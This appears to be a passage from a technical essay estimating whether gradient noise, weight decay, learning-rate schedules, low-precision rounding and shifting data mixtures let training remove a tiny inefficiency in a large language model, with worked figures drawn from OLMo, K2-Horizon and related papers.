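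Merrill and colleagues found the noise scale much less useful for OLMo. They took saved versions of the 1B and 7B models and trained several copies of each on another 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest that did not noticeably harm the loss. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the 7B model it did not follow the same trend.

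Merrill and colleagues point to the theory's assumptions. The theory describes plain SGD with equal curvature in all directions, but OLMo was trained with Adam. Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale underestimates the critical batch size for language models, but by much less. They suggest that curvature is uneven because some words are more common than others. They also note that the two groups defined the critical batch size differently, with the OLMo definition closer to the largest batch that training can tolerate.

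The OLMo test treated two losses as equal if they were within 0.01 of each other. That is a sensible tolerance for choosing a batch size, but it is 10,000 times the millionth of a nat in our running example. A batch size can pass this test and still affect whether training removes a very small inefficiency.

The noise scale of the whole gradient is a weighted average over directions, so even a perfect measurement of it would not give the noise along any one of them. For a single direction, the same definition gives σ²/g², which equals (s/δ)², the number of tokens at which the push matches the noise. The average weights each direction's value by its squared slope, so steep directions dominate it and a very faint one has almost no effect. The whole gradient can have a noise scale of a million tokens while a faint direction has one of 10 billion.

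With minibatches of 33.6 million tokens, a noise scale of a million tokens makes the error in the whole gradient about 17% as long as the gradient. For a loss gap of a millionth of a nat with s = 0.1, the error along the relevant direction is about 17 times the slope. Almost every step would look like good progress to a developer, but nearly half the steps would go the wrong way in that one direction.

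### What a millionth of a nat is worth in training

We can also judge the size of the loss gap by how much ordinary training would lower the loss by the same amount. Mircea and colleagues fitted curves to the training losses of their own models and of two OLMo models. After an abrupt slowdown early in training, the loss falls roughly as a power of the number of steps. For OLMo 7B the exponent is 0.053, so doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by about 3.6%.

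If the loss L(N) falls as N to the power −r, then after N tokens it is falling by rL(N)/N per token. Extending the OLMo 7B curve to 15.1 trillion tokens, at 4.2 million tokens per step, gives a loss of about 1.85 nats. At that point, the loss would fall by a millionth of a nat about every 150 million tokens, or about every five steps at K2-Horizon's batch size.

This is a long extrapolation, and the formula lets the loss fall towards zero even though text is partly unpredictable. Progress would slow more than the curve implies as the loss approached its true floor, so the real figure could be several times higher. But lowering the learning rate at the end of a run usually speeds up progress for a while.

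By this measure, stopping training five steps early would raise the final loss by about as much as the inefficiency does. This supports Carlsmith's suspicion that such a small difference would be too small to notice among the effects of developers' ordinary choices. But the comparison is little help in estimating how long the gradient would take to remove the inefficiency, because ordinary progress comes mostly from directions with much steeper slopes. With s = 0.1, the push against the inefficiency needs 10 billion tokens just to match the noise, about 65 times as many as training needs to reduce the overall loss by the amount the inefficiency adds.

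### Beating the noise without arriving

The distance L cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio, but it does affect the number of steps needed. With plain gradient descent, each step moves the parameters by the learning rate times the slope, or ηδ/L, so covering the distance L takes L²/(ηδ) steps. Doubling L quadruples the number of steps, because the path is twice as long and the slope is half as steep.

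Suppose the efficient version differs from the inefficient one by a thousandth in each of a million weights, so the distance L between them is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss gap of a millionth of a nat, moving from the inefficient version to the efficient one takes 10 million steps. A run the length of K2-Horizon's has 450,000 steps, which is 4.5% of that.

If s is 0.1, random wandering over the same run typically covers about 0.12% of the distance to the efficient version. The drift is 39 times as large, so a statistician who knew which weight changes to measure could be almost certain that the gradient was pushing against the inefficiency. But more than 95% of the distance would remain. At the same batch size, covering all of it would take about 340 trillion tokens.

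Plain gradient descent can move the weights a distance of at most √(ηδT) in T steps, which is about 0.21 in this example. For the run to be long enough, the required change in each weight would have to be only a fifth as large.

Training on more tokens does not necessarily make the parameters drift further. The extra tokens in the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run make its signal-to-noise ratio 1.7 times that of the largest K2-Horizon run, but the two runs had almost the same number of steps, so at the same learning rate their parameters would drift about the same distance. OLMo 1B trained on far less data but took about four times as many steps, so its parameters would drift about four times as far.

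L is hard to estimate for a real inefficiency. Kishino and colleagues compared how Pythia's weights and predictions changed over 10,000 steps late in training. The squared distance the weights had moved grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. The corresponding measure for the predictions grew much more slowly, roughly as the fifth root of the number of steps. One explanation they offer is that many different settings of the weights produce the same predictions. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. So the distance between two trained models is weak evidence of the distance from an inefficient model to the nearest efficient one, which could be much shorter.

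Adam can make the journey much faster, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. When noise dominates, this size is roughly the per-token noise divided by √B. Suppose the noise is independent across the million weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token in each. Averaged over a minibatch of 33.6 million tokens, it falls to about 0.000017. With a learning rate of 0.0003, which Merrill and colleagues give for OLMo 7B, Adam then moves each weight as far as plain gradient descent would with a learning rate of about 17. The journey takes around 57,000 steps instead of 10 million, which fits easily into the run. The signal-to-noise ratio stays at 39, but the number of steps now depends on the gradient noise from everything else the weights are used for. If other text made each weight's gradient ten times noisier, without adding noise along the path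 itself, Adam's steps would be ten times smaller and the journey would take about 570,000 steps, more than the whole run.

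## What stops the drift from growing for the whole run?

The calculations so far assume that the drift grows at the same rate throughout a run. This requires the slope of the loss to stay the same as the parameters move, and the weights to keep every update in full. In an ordinary run, the slope changes because the loss is curved, weight decay shrinks what earlier steps added, and computers round each weight to a limited number of digits.

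### Curvature

Suppose the loss has slope g at the starting point but flattens out as the parameters move downhill, so that after a distance x the remaining slope is g − hx. The constant h is the curvature. A step of plain SGD changes x to

x + η(g − hx) + noise = (1 − ηh)x + ηg + noise

Each step therefore keeps a fraction 1 − ηh of the existing displacement and adds ηg. The average displacement x stops growing when a step removes as much as it adds, which happens when ηhx = ηg, or x = g/h. The remaining distance to that point shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηh at every step, so the drift covers about 63% of the distance in 1/(ηh) steps and 95% in three times as many.

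Old noise fades in the same way. If x has variance V, one step changes the variance to (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²/B. When ηh is small, (1 − ηh)² is about 1 − 2ηh, so V stops growing when 2ηhV = η²σ²/B. The variance settles at ησ²/(2hB), and the signal-to-noise ratio becomes

g/h ÷ σ√(η/(2hB)) = (g/σ)√(2B/(ηh))

This is the earlier formula, (g/σ)√N, with N replaced by 2B/(ηh). The replacement is twice the number of tokens in 1/(ηh) steps and does not depend on the length of the run.

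Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, used these equations as a simple model of training. They treated the loss as a bowl with a different curvature in each direction, and assumed that the noise acts independently along those directions. A higher learning rate makes the weights settle sooner in each direction but leaves more jitter, which a larger batch reduces. At low learning rates, momentum of strength β acts like a learning rate of η/(1 − β), so the common setting of 0.9 shortens the settling time tenfold. Though crude, the model correctly predicted how the best batch size for real networks changes with the choice of optimizer, including Adam.

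*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes the settled state as the stationary distribution of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk pulled back toward a center as if by a spring. In the simulations of *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), the settled variance was inversely proportional to the batch size, and the flatter of two directions took longer to settle.

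The drift can grow linearly for a whole run only in a very flat direction. Plain SGD becomes unstable when ηh, the learning rate times the curvature, exceeds 2. For the drift to keep growing through the 450,000 steps of the largest K2-Horizon run, ηh must be below about 1/450,000, so the curvature must be at most about a millionth of the value at which training becomes unstable.

If the efficient version of the model lies at the bottom of the bowl, the drift stops because the model has reached that version. A bowl of depth δ whose lowest point is a distance L away has curvature 2δ/L². With the earlier figures for plain gradient descent (a loss gap of a millionth of a nat, a distance of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1), the drift would take about 5 million steps to settle, so the run would end long before curvature had much effect.

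The drift can stop early when other text depends on the same weights. Suppose this dependence makes the curvature a thousand times greater but leaves the initial slope unchanged. The drift then settles after about 5,000 steps, a thousandth of the way to the efficient version. Moving in a straight line all the way to the efficient version would raise the loss by about a thousandth of a nat. Training could still get there, but only by a curved path along which other weights adjust.

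The bowl is g²/(2h) nats deep, and the settled jitter adds ησ²/(4B) nats to the average loss. The first divided by the second equals the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so when that ratio is below 1, jitter along the direction raises the loss more than removing the inefficiency lowers it.

### Weight decay as a moving average

Weight decay works like curvature, with the decay setting λ in place of h. At each step, AdamW multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ and then adds an update. A steady push in an otherwise flat direction therefore stops adding displacement after a few multiples of 1/(ηλ) steps, and N becomes 2B/(ηλ). Unlike curvature, weight decay is equally strong in every direction, except for a few parameters that developers usually exempt, such as those in normalization layers.

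Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, give a helpful way to picture this. They rewrite the AdamW rule as

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight + ηλ × (update ÷ λ)

where "update" means Adam's rescaled gradient with its sign reversed. This is the formula for an exponential moving average, in which each new value enters with a small share and every older value fades slightly. AdamW's weights are therefore an average of past updates, with an averaging window of about 1/(ηλ) steps. An update from one window ago counts 37% as much as the latest one, and an update from ten windows ago counts 0.005% as much.

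If the window is what matters, its best length should depend on the amount of data. Wang and Aitchison tested this by training two kinds of image classifier on subsets of ImageNet, and a 124-million-parameter language model on a quarter, a half and all of a web-text dataset. As the dataset grew, the best weight decay fell sharply, while the best window stayed roughly constant when measured in passes through the data.

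With a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, a weight decay of 0.1 and minibatches of 16 million tokens, ηλ is 3×10⁻⁵ and the window is about 33,000 steps, or 0.53 trillion tokens. That is about 3.6% of a run of 15 trillion tokens. For a loss gap of a millionth of a nat with s = 1, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 3.9 without weight decay. Weight decay cuts N from 15 trillion to 1.07 trillion and the ratio to about 1.0, which raises the chance that noise outweighs the push from about one in 20,000 to 15%.

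Tokens beyond the window don't add to the displacement. At the same settings, a run of 150 trillion tokens would end with the same drift, the same diffusion and the same ratio between them. Someone who saved the weights throughout the longer run could average them and detect the push more reliably, but the finished model keeps only what the last few windows contributed.

The largest K2-Horizon run used weaker weight decay. If its weights shrank by one part in 100,000 at every step, its window was about 100,000 steps, or 3.4 trillion tokens. That would lower its ratio from 3.9 to 2.6.

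The limit on distance can matter more than the limit on the ratio. In the earlier Adam example, drifting to the efficient version took about 57,000 steps at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴. With a weight decay of 0.1, the drift levels off at the distance it would otherwise cover in 33,000 steps, so it gets no further than 58% of the way, however long the run.

This assumes that the rest of training holds the other weights in place and that the efficient version needs additional weight. Decay pulls weights towards zero, which may not be near the inefficient version. If the inefficiency depends on weights that nothing else in training supports, decay helps remove it, as it helps remove unused circuits in small networks.

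### The best window for a long run

Developers choose the weight decay, so they partly control the window. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters to find the best setting. Their main runs used 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For most combinations of model size and dataset size, they tried several batch sizes and varied the weight decay by factors of two. They then found which window, as a fraction of the run, gave the lowest loss on held-out text.

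When they changed only the batch size, the best fraction hardly moved until the batches became very large. It fell steadily as they increased the number of tokens per parameter. Their summary gives about 1.0 (the whole run) for one token per parameter and 0.01 for 1,000. But their fitted formula gives nearly 0.03 for 1,000, and one token per parameter is outside the range of their main runs.

| Tokens per parameter | Best window from the fitted formula |
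|---|---|
| 20 | 22% of the run |
| 200 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

The best window still grows in absolute terms. At a fixed model size, it is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, so a run with 100 times the data has a window about nine times as long. Wang and Aitchison's rule would make it 100 times as long, but their experiments repeated the same data many times, while the *Power Lines* runs used each token once.

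A window covering the whole run isn't best, even though a longer window averages away more noise. One likely reason is that an old update becomes less useful as the model's parameters change.

The choice of window makes little difference to the overall loss. For a 111-million-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, tuning the weight decay lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805. That improvement is still 5,000 times the loss gap in the running example.

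Bergsma and colleagues add a caveat about the moving-average picture. It treats the updates as independent of the weights, but each update depends on the current weights, and so on all the updates before it. With curvature, for example, the push weakens as the weights move. A small early push can also steer a model towards one of two very different solutions. That push fades from the average within a few windows, but every later update depends on which solution the model moved towards. Bergsma and colleagues keep the picture because its predictions match their experiments. It reliably describes how long an update's direct contribution lasts, but it doesn't show that early training no longer affects the model.

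### Lowering the learning rate

The window of 1/(ηλ) steps lengthens as the learning rate falls. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same team, calculates how much each update contributes to the final weights under any learning rate schedule. Each update starts with a share equal to ηλ at its own step, and every later step shrinks that share by a fraction equal to that step's ηλ. As the learning rate falls, new updates start with smaller shares and the shares of earlier updates shrink more slowly, so the contributions become more even.

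We can apply their formula to the example with a 33,000-step window at the peak learning rate. The table leaves out the short warm-up and uses a loss gap of a millionth of a nat with s = 1.

| Setting | Half the total contribution comes from | Effective N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay, constant rate | last 50% of the run | 15 trillion | 3.9 |
| Weight decay, constant rate | last 2.5% | 1.1 trillion | 1.0 |
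| Weight decay, linear fall to a tenth of the peak | last 15% | 5.5 trillion | 2.4 |
| Weight decay, linear fall to zero | last 22% | 6.4 trillion | 2.5 |

An ordinary learning rate schedule therefore reverses much of the drop in the ratio that weight decay causes. In a flat direction without weight decay, lowering the learning rate reduced the ratio slightly because it made the contributions less even. When something pulls the weights back, lowering the learning rate raises the ratio.

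The gain comes entirely from smaller diffusion. The contributions still add up to 1, so the drift settles at the same distance as before. In the Adam example, that is still 58% of the way to the efficient version.

*Power Lines* also lowered the learning rate to zero in its runs, and it measured the window at the peak learning rate. Combining its fitted formula with this schedule gives a ratio that grows by a factor of about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in data at a fixed model size. Without weight decay, the factor would be 3.2. More data still helps a faint signal, but less than the square-root law implies.

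*Straight to Zero* reports experiments on models with 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in which lowering the learning rate linearly to zero usually beat the common practice of stopping at a tenth of the peak. A 610-million-parameter model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the common schedule. The advantage grew with smaller, noisier batches, which is consistent with the schedule working by averaging out noise. Lowering the rate to zero did worse at two tokens per parameter, because such a short run needs large steps to move away from its random starting weights.

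In one test in the paper, the team looked for the averaging window directly by measuring finished models' loss on their own training batches, in the original order. Models whose learning rate stayed constant or fell to a tenth of its peak fitted the last batches especially well, but models whose rate fell to zero did not. The moving-average picture predicts this because the last updates make up a large share of the average in the first two cases and a tiny share in the third.

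This explanation doesn't account for everything about learning-rate schedules. Holding the rate constant and then dropping it quickly to zero gave a lower loss than lowering it steadily to a tenth of its peak, even though it spreads the contributions less evenly. The team concludes that very small final steps have a separate benefit, probably because they let the model settle to the bottom of a valley in the loss surface.

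### Updates too small to store

BF16, a common 16-bit format for storing weights, keeps eight significant binary digits, so the nearest numbers it can represent on either side of a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away. Ordinary rounding picks the closest available number. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) explains that an update smaller than |w|/512 therefore always disappears, and that for some weights the limit is as high as |w|/256. The next step starts from the same stored number, so even a million such updates in the same direction leave the weight unchanged.

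The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. The optimizer updates the master copy, and the computer rounds it to 16 bits only for the heavy calculations. Updates as small as about |w|/34,000,000 can then change a weight. In the Adam example, the weak signal moves each weight by about 1.7×10⁻⁸ per step. For a weight of 0.02, that is over 2,000 times too small to register in BF16, but about 30 times the smallest update that registers in the 32-bit format.

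Singh measured the difference in models that control robots. With weights in BF16 and no master copy, rounding erased 79–99% of the updates in one model at its default learning rate. With a master copy, at most 0.2% of weights stayed unchanged in a step. The final training loss differed little, at 0.29 or 0.30 without a full master copy and 0.26 with one, but the copy raised the success rate on simulated tasks from 59% to 70%. That gap shrank to four points when the robot revised its plan more often. At a learning rate ten times lower, where rounding erases a larger share of updates, the master copy raised success from 4% to 49%. Nine of the twelve open codebases Singh checked had a default or documented recipe without the master copy. Five of those trained only or almost only small add-on weights, at learning rates where an update as large as the learning rate survives. Most AdamW updates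 are smaller than that, and Singh did not measure what happens to them in these five codebases.

In several of these codebases, rounding also cancelled weight decay. In the worked example, decay changes a weight by three parts in 100,000 per step, but BF16 rounds away any change smaller than one part in 512. A developer could therefore set a weight decay of 0.1 and still get an infinite averaging window.

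A master copy of the weights delays the effect of small updates on the model's behaviour. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes how this happens in reinforcement learning. Small updates accumulate in the master weight, but the 16-bit copy that generates the model's answers doesn't change until the master passes the midpoint between two adjacent 16-bit values. The copy then rounds to the next value.

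*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that only 1.16% of BF16 weights had changed after the first four optimizer steps, compared with 9.21% for FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing. On two mathematics contests, the BF16 models trailed at first but usually caught up later, as expected if the updates were delayed rather than lost.

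### When noise protects the signal

Gradient noise can carry a small push through the rounding. An update that is too small to survive alone may survive when noise is added to it, because the sum sometimes crosses a midpoint, and crosses slightly more often in the direction of the push. How well this works depends on the size of the noise in each step compared with the gap between available numbers. If the noise follows a bell curve, we can calculate the share of a tiny push that survives on average:

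| Noise per step, as a fraction of the gap | Share of the push that survives |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% |
| 1/4 | 43% |
| 1/10 | 0.003% |

Near a weight of 0.02, adjacent BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. When gradients are mostly noise, a typical Adam step is about a quarter of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁴, the noise is a little over half the gap between values, and nearly all of the consistent push survives rounding, even without a higher-precision master copy of the weights. At a tenth of that learning rate, the noise is about 6% of the gap, and practically none of the push survives without a master copy. Lowering the learning rate to average out noise can therefore also erase the signal in a low-precision run.

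Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with a higher probability for the closer number, so that the average result equals the exact value. If a weight should move by a hundredth of the gap between two neighboring numbers the format can hold, it stays put 99 times in 100 on average and moves the whole gap once. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (Ozkara, Yu and Park, 2025) describes an implementation that adds random digits below the last one the format can hold, then cuts off everything below that digit.

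Language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, trained entirely in BF16 with stochastic rounding, predicted better than models trained with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that stochastic rounding brought BF16 weights close to 32-bit performance even at the smallest batch sizes, where each update carries the least information. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), ordinary rounding of BF16 weights raised the best learning rate for fine-tuning, and stochastic rounding returned it to the 32-bit value.

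Stochastic rounding preserves the average update, but its random jumps add to the diffusion, which matters most when updates are small. A single run may also go many steps before a jump occurs. In a toy problem with a falling learning rate, Ozkara and colleagues found that 32-bit updates reached the goal in 4,600 steps, while BF16 with stochastic rounding took 7,700 on average. Raising the minimum learning rate fivefold removed the difference.

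### Training with four-bit numbers

Developers save computation by using even shorter number formats for the matrix multiplications that make up most of training. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible codes, so these formats divide the values into small blocks, each with its own scale. *FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold below which this kind of training stops working well.

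One analysis models a single gradient step with random rounding error that averages to zero. The true gradient lowers the loss, while the rounding error raises it by an amount that depends on the curvature and the square of the learning rate. The best step is therefore smaller when the gradient is noisier, so each step makes less progress. In this analysis, which assumes the best possible step size and makes other simplifications, training becomes less effective when the average gradient per parameter falls below about √3 (1.7) times the standard deviation of the rounding error.

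In a simulation with a bowl-shaped loss, progress stopped when the rounding error was twice the critical level and nearly matched full-precision training when the error was half the critical level. In a 60-million-parameter language model, switching to more precise gradients partway through training closed the gap to the full-precision run. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 200 billion tokens ended with a slightly higher loss than its 16-bit counterpart, and a short final phase with more precise gradients removed the difference.

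The threshold applies to the whole gradient. The part that comes from a very faint inefficiency is far below both the rounding error and the minibatch noise from the start. If the rounding error averages to zero, this part still accumulates, and the error only adds to the diffusion. When rounding error and minibatch noise have equal variance along a direction, the rounding error lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2, and the faint part needs twice as many tokens to match the noise.

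Much therefore depends on whether the errors average to zero. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format with larger blocks and coarser scales than the one Chmiel and colleagues preferred. Rounding the weight gradients caused most of the damage, and stochastic rounding did not prevent it. Applying a fixed rotation to the numbers before rounding did, but random rotations failed. They conclude that the errors had a consistent structure that more randomness could not remove.

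A consistent error in the gradient pushes the weights steadily in one direction, just as a real signal does. If the error opposes the signal and is larger, the weights drift the wrong way, and a longer run takes them further. This kind of problem may also appear late. Chmiel and colleagues cite an earlier 8-bit run that became unstable only in the later stages of training on 2 trillion tokens.

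## What happens when the data or the model changes during training?

A gradient signal accumulates in proportion to the number of steps only if it keeps pointing the same way. In a real run, the average gradient along a given direction changes when developers deliberately change the data. It also changes as the model learns, because the same text produces a different gradient late in training than it did early on. Statisticians call this change non-stationarity.

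### Planned changes in the data

*K2-Horizon* documents every stage of a recent recipe. Its largest model went through five changes of data or context length (the amount of text a model can use at once) before fine-tuning:

| Stage | Tokens | Data and context | Learning rate | Average loss, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, phase 1 | 7.05 trillion | First mixture, 8k tokens | Peak | ends at 0.88 |
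| Pre-training, phase 2 | 8.05 trillion | More web text, less source code, more reasoning about code | Peak | 1.10 to 0.98 |
| Mid-training 1 | 1.09 trillion | Curated text and records of AI agents at work, 32k | Falls to 10% of peak | 0.81 to 0.65 |
| Mid-training 2 | 0.50 trillion | 128k | 10% of peak | 0.51 to 0.46 |
| Mid-training 3 | 0.12 trillion | 512k | 10% of peak | 0.47 to 0.45 |
| Mid-training 4 | 0.20 trillion | 512k | 10% of peak | 0.45 to 0.41 |

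The losses are not comparable between stages because the text changes, and some text is easier to predict. At the start of phase 2, the team also discarded Adam's running averages and raised the learning rate from almost zero back to its peak over 1,000 steps. After mid-training, the team trained five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and fine-tuned that model on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

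*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes a similar sequence. The developers trained the model on 14.6 trillion tokens of general text, then on 3 trillion with more code and higher-quality material, then in two specialized stages of under 400 billion tokens each. In the first specialized stage, they took 21% of the text from the pre-training data to make the change less abrupt.

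A new data mixture can change how strongly training penalizes a habit, and sometimes makes training reward it instead. Suppose a habit of planning ahead slightly worsens a model's predictions of web pages but improves its predictions of what an agent does next. Pre-training then pushes against the habit and mid-training pushes in favour of it. In the K2-Horizon run, mid-training took 11% of the steps but accounted for 4% of the learning rate summed over all steps. In a flat direction without weight decay, mid-training's push would have to be about 22 times as strong as pre-training's to cancel it. With the run's actual weight decay, which shrinks the effect of older updates, about four times would be enough.

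### A push that changes sign

Suppose a push of size g keeps its sign for W steps, then takes a new sign at random, and continues like this for T steps. Each block of W steps moves the parameters by ηgW in one direction or the other. There are T/W blocks, and their random signs mostly cancel, which leaves a typical total of √(T/W) blocks' worth:

ηgW × √(T/W) = ηg√(TW)

A push that never changed sign would move the parameters by ηgT. With T = 10⁶ and W = 10⁴, there are 100 blocks, and a push whose sign can change from block to block typically moves the parameters by 10 blocks' worth instead of 100.

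The signal-to-noise ratio also changes. Diffusion is ησ√(T/B), so the ratio is now (g/σ)√(WB), which doesn't depend on T. A longer run therefore never raises the ratio above the level it reaches within one block. At 33.6 million tokens per step, a block of 10,000 steps contains 336 billion tokens. For a loss gap of a millionth of a nat with s = 0.1, the ratio stays at about 5.8. The movement is then larger than the noise, but its direction is random, so it is as likely to strengthen the inefficiency as to weaken it.

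A real penalty might change sign from block to block but still favour one direction. If it opposes the inefficiency in 55% of blocks and supports it in 45%, the average push is g/10 per block, which accumulates in proportion to T. After 100 blocks, this accumulated push is about as large as the random part, and after 10,000 blocks it is ten times as large.

A penalty that varies in size but keeps its sign still accumulates at its average rate. Over a long run, a slope of 10⁻⁴ that appears in one step out of every hundred moves the parameters as far as a constant slope of 10⁻⁶. If the steps with the penalty come at random, a million-step run contains about 10,000 of them, give or take 100, so the total varies by only 1%.

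This affects which kinds of extra reasoning training could remove. Training applies the full average penalty to reasoning that is usually useless and, in rare cases, harmful. When reasoning hurts on some text but helps on other text, the penalty is only the difference between the harm and the benefit, which can change sign when the developers change the data mixture.

### Other pushes that last

Other training text may be a bigger threat to a faint signal than minibatch noise. It can push along the same direction in parameter space for reasons unrelated to the inefficiency. The average slope g already includes any such push that lasts for the whole run. If a push lasts for only part of the run, it adds a separate amount that also grows linearly during that time.

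The table compares movements along one direction over a million steps. It uses s = 0.1 and a distance L of 1 for the noise, with 33.6 million tokens per step. The movements are divided by the learning rate, which affects them all equally.

| Source of movement | Typical total |
|---|---|
| Steady slope of 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| The same slope, with a random sign every 10,000 steps | 0.1 |
| Minibatch noise | 0.02 |
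| Unrelated slope of 10⁻³ during 1% of the run | 10 |

The unrelated slope moves the parameters ten times as far as the steady one, and nearly 600 times as far as the noise. A longer run helps the steady slope catch up only if the unrelated slope does not last longer too. If the unrelated slope always lasts 10,000 steps, the steady one catches up after 10 million steps. But if the developers always spend 1% of the run on the text that causes the unrelated slope, the movement from both slopes grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the steady one never catches up.

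Timing also matters when curvature or weight decay pulls the parameters back. If both pushes last long enough for their displacements to settle, the unrelated push moves the parameters 1,000 times as far as the steady one. Once the unrelated push stops, its displacement shrinks by 63% in each settling time, and after about seven settling times it is smaller than the steady push's displacement. A burst early in training may therefore have little direct effect on the final parameters, while one near the end can determine where they finish.

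An unrelated push in a random direction would almost never be this strong along the direction that matters. Two random directions in a space of 375 billion dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a push along one typically has only 1.6 millionths of its strength along the other. The K2-Horizon team shortened any gradient longer than 1, which happened in only 1.5% of phase 1 steps and 0.5% of phase 2 steps. Even a gradient of length 1 would usually have a slope of only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ along a randomly chosen direction. If that slope lasted for 1% of the run, it would move the parameters about 60 times less than a slope of 10⁻⁶ sustained for the whole run.

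A competing slope of 10⁻³ therefore requires text that relies on some of the same weights as the inefficiency. This is plausible for general reasoning, which a model might use on many kinds of text. Mircea and colleagues measured how much the gradients from different tokens cancel on each parameter. They divided the size of the combined gradient by the sum of the individual gradients' sizes and subtracted the result from 1, so the measure is 0 when all tokens push the parameter the same way and 1 when they cancel completely.

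When the slopes from different tokens nearly cancel, a small change in the data mixture can create a large push. Suppose half the tokens give a parameter a slope of +10⁻³ and the other half give it −10⁻³. Changing the split to 51% and 49% leaves an average slope of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times the steady slope in the table. The push continues until the parameters have moved far enough to restore the balance.

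### Chasing a moving optimum

Engineers faced a version of this problem with adaptive filters before they trained large neural networks. An adaptive filter keeps adjusting its weights to match a signal, for example to remove noise from a recording. If conditions change, the best weights change too, and the filter has to follow them.

*Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter* (Widrow, McCool and colleagues, 1976) analyses a filter that follows noisy gradients down a bowl-shaped error surface whose lowest point moves at random. Gradient noise adds error in proportion to the speed of adaptation, and lagging behind the moving lowest point adds error in inverse proportion to it. The sum of the two errors is smallest when they are equal.

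For SGD, suppose the optimum moves a distance Δ in the same direction at every step. A step closes a fraction ηh of the gap between the parameters and the optimum, where h is the curvature. The gap stops growing when a step closes as much as the optimum has just opened, so the lag settles at Δ/(ηh). Adding its square to the variance of the settled noise gives the average squared distance from the optimum:

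Δ²/(ηh)² + ησ²/(2hB)

A low learning rate makes the lag term large, and a high one makes the noise term large. Unlike the lag error that Widrow and colleagues found, this lag term contains the square of the learning rate. The difference arises because the optimum here moves steadily in one direction, whereas random movements partly cancel while the filter catches up.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a bound of the same form for a broad class of bowl-shaped losses, with an added term for the distance from the starting point that shrinks as training continues. No learning rate can reduce the other two terms to zero together. When noise is the main difficulty, the best learning rate is proportional to the cube root of Δ²/σ². If the optimum moves eight times more slowly, the best learning rate is four times lower and the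 typical distance from the optimum halves. They also show that starting with a high learning rate and lowering it in stages towards the best value is quicker than using that value from the beginning.

A faint signal makes the trade-off worse because training must average over more steps to detect it, which makes it slower to follow a moving optimum. With s = 0.8, a loss gap of a millionth of a nat matches the noise after 640 billion tokens, or about 19,000 steps at K2-Horizon's batch size. If the direction that removes the inefficiency changes completely every few thousand steps, no learning rate will let training both detect it and follow it. With s = 0.1, the signal matches the noise after only about 300 steps, so training could follow a direction that changes much faster.

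Cutler and colleagues also distinguish data that change with time from data that react to the learner. A lender's decisions, for instance, can alter the credit scores that its model later uses. Reinforcement learning data react to the learner by design, since the model learns from the results of its own actions. When the data react to the learner, their method follows an equilibrium, a set of parameters that is optimal for the data those same parameters produce. These parameters are not guaranteed to have the lowest loss overall.

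Language models show the same tension between lag and noise when new data arrive. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs on this question. The main runs started with a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10% to 48% were mathematics.

When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text gave the lowest loss on mathematics, because the later steps were too small to make full use of text that arrived late. When the learning rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematics for the end worked better, because the steps stayed large and the last text had the most influence.

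The paper also tested different times to start lowering the learning rate. In all 19 comparisons, it was best to keep the rate high after the mathematics data was added and lower it only over the last 10–40% of the remaining steps. The high rate lets the model adapt to the new data, and lowering it at the end averages out the noise.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found a related conflict between lowering the learning rate and saving the best text for last. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. When the best text came last, lowering the learning rate less and averaging the last few saved versions of the model raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% compared with training on the text in random order. K2-Horizon's developers similarly held the learning rate at its peak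 until the end of each pre-training phase, then started mid-training from the average of four saved versions.

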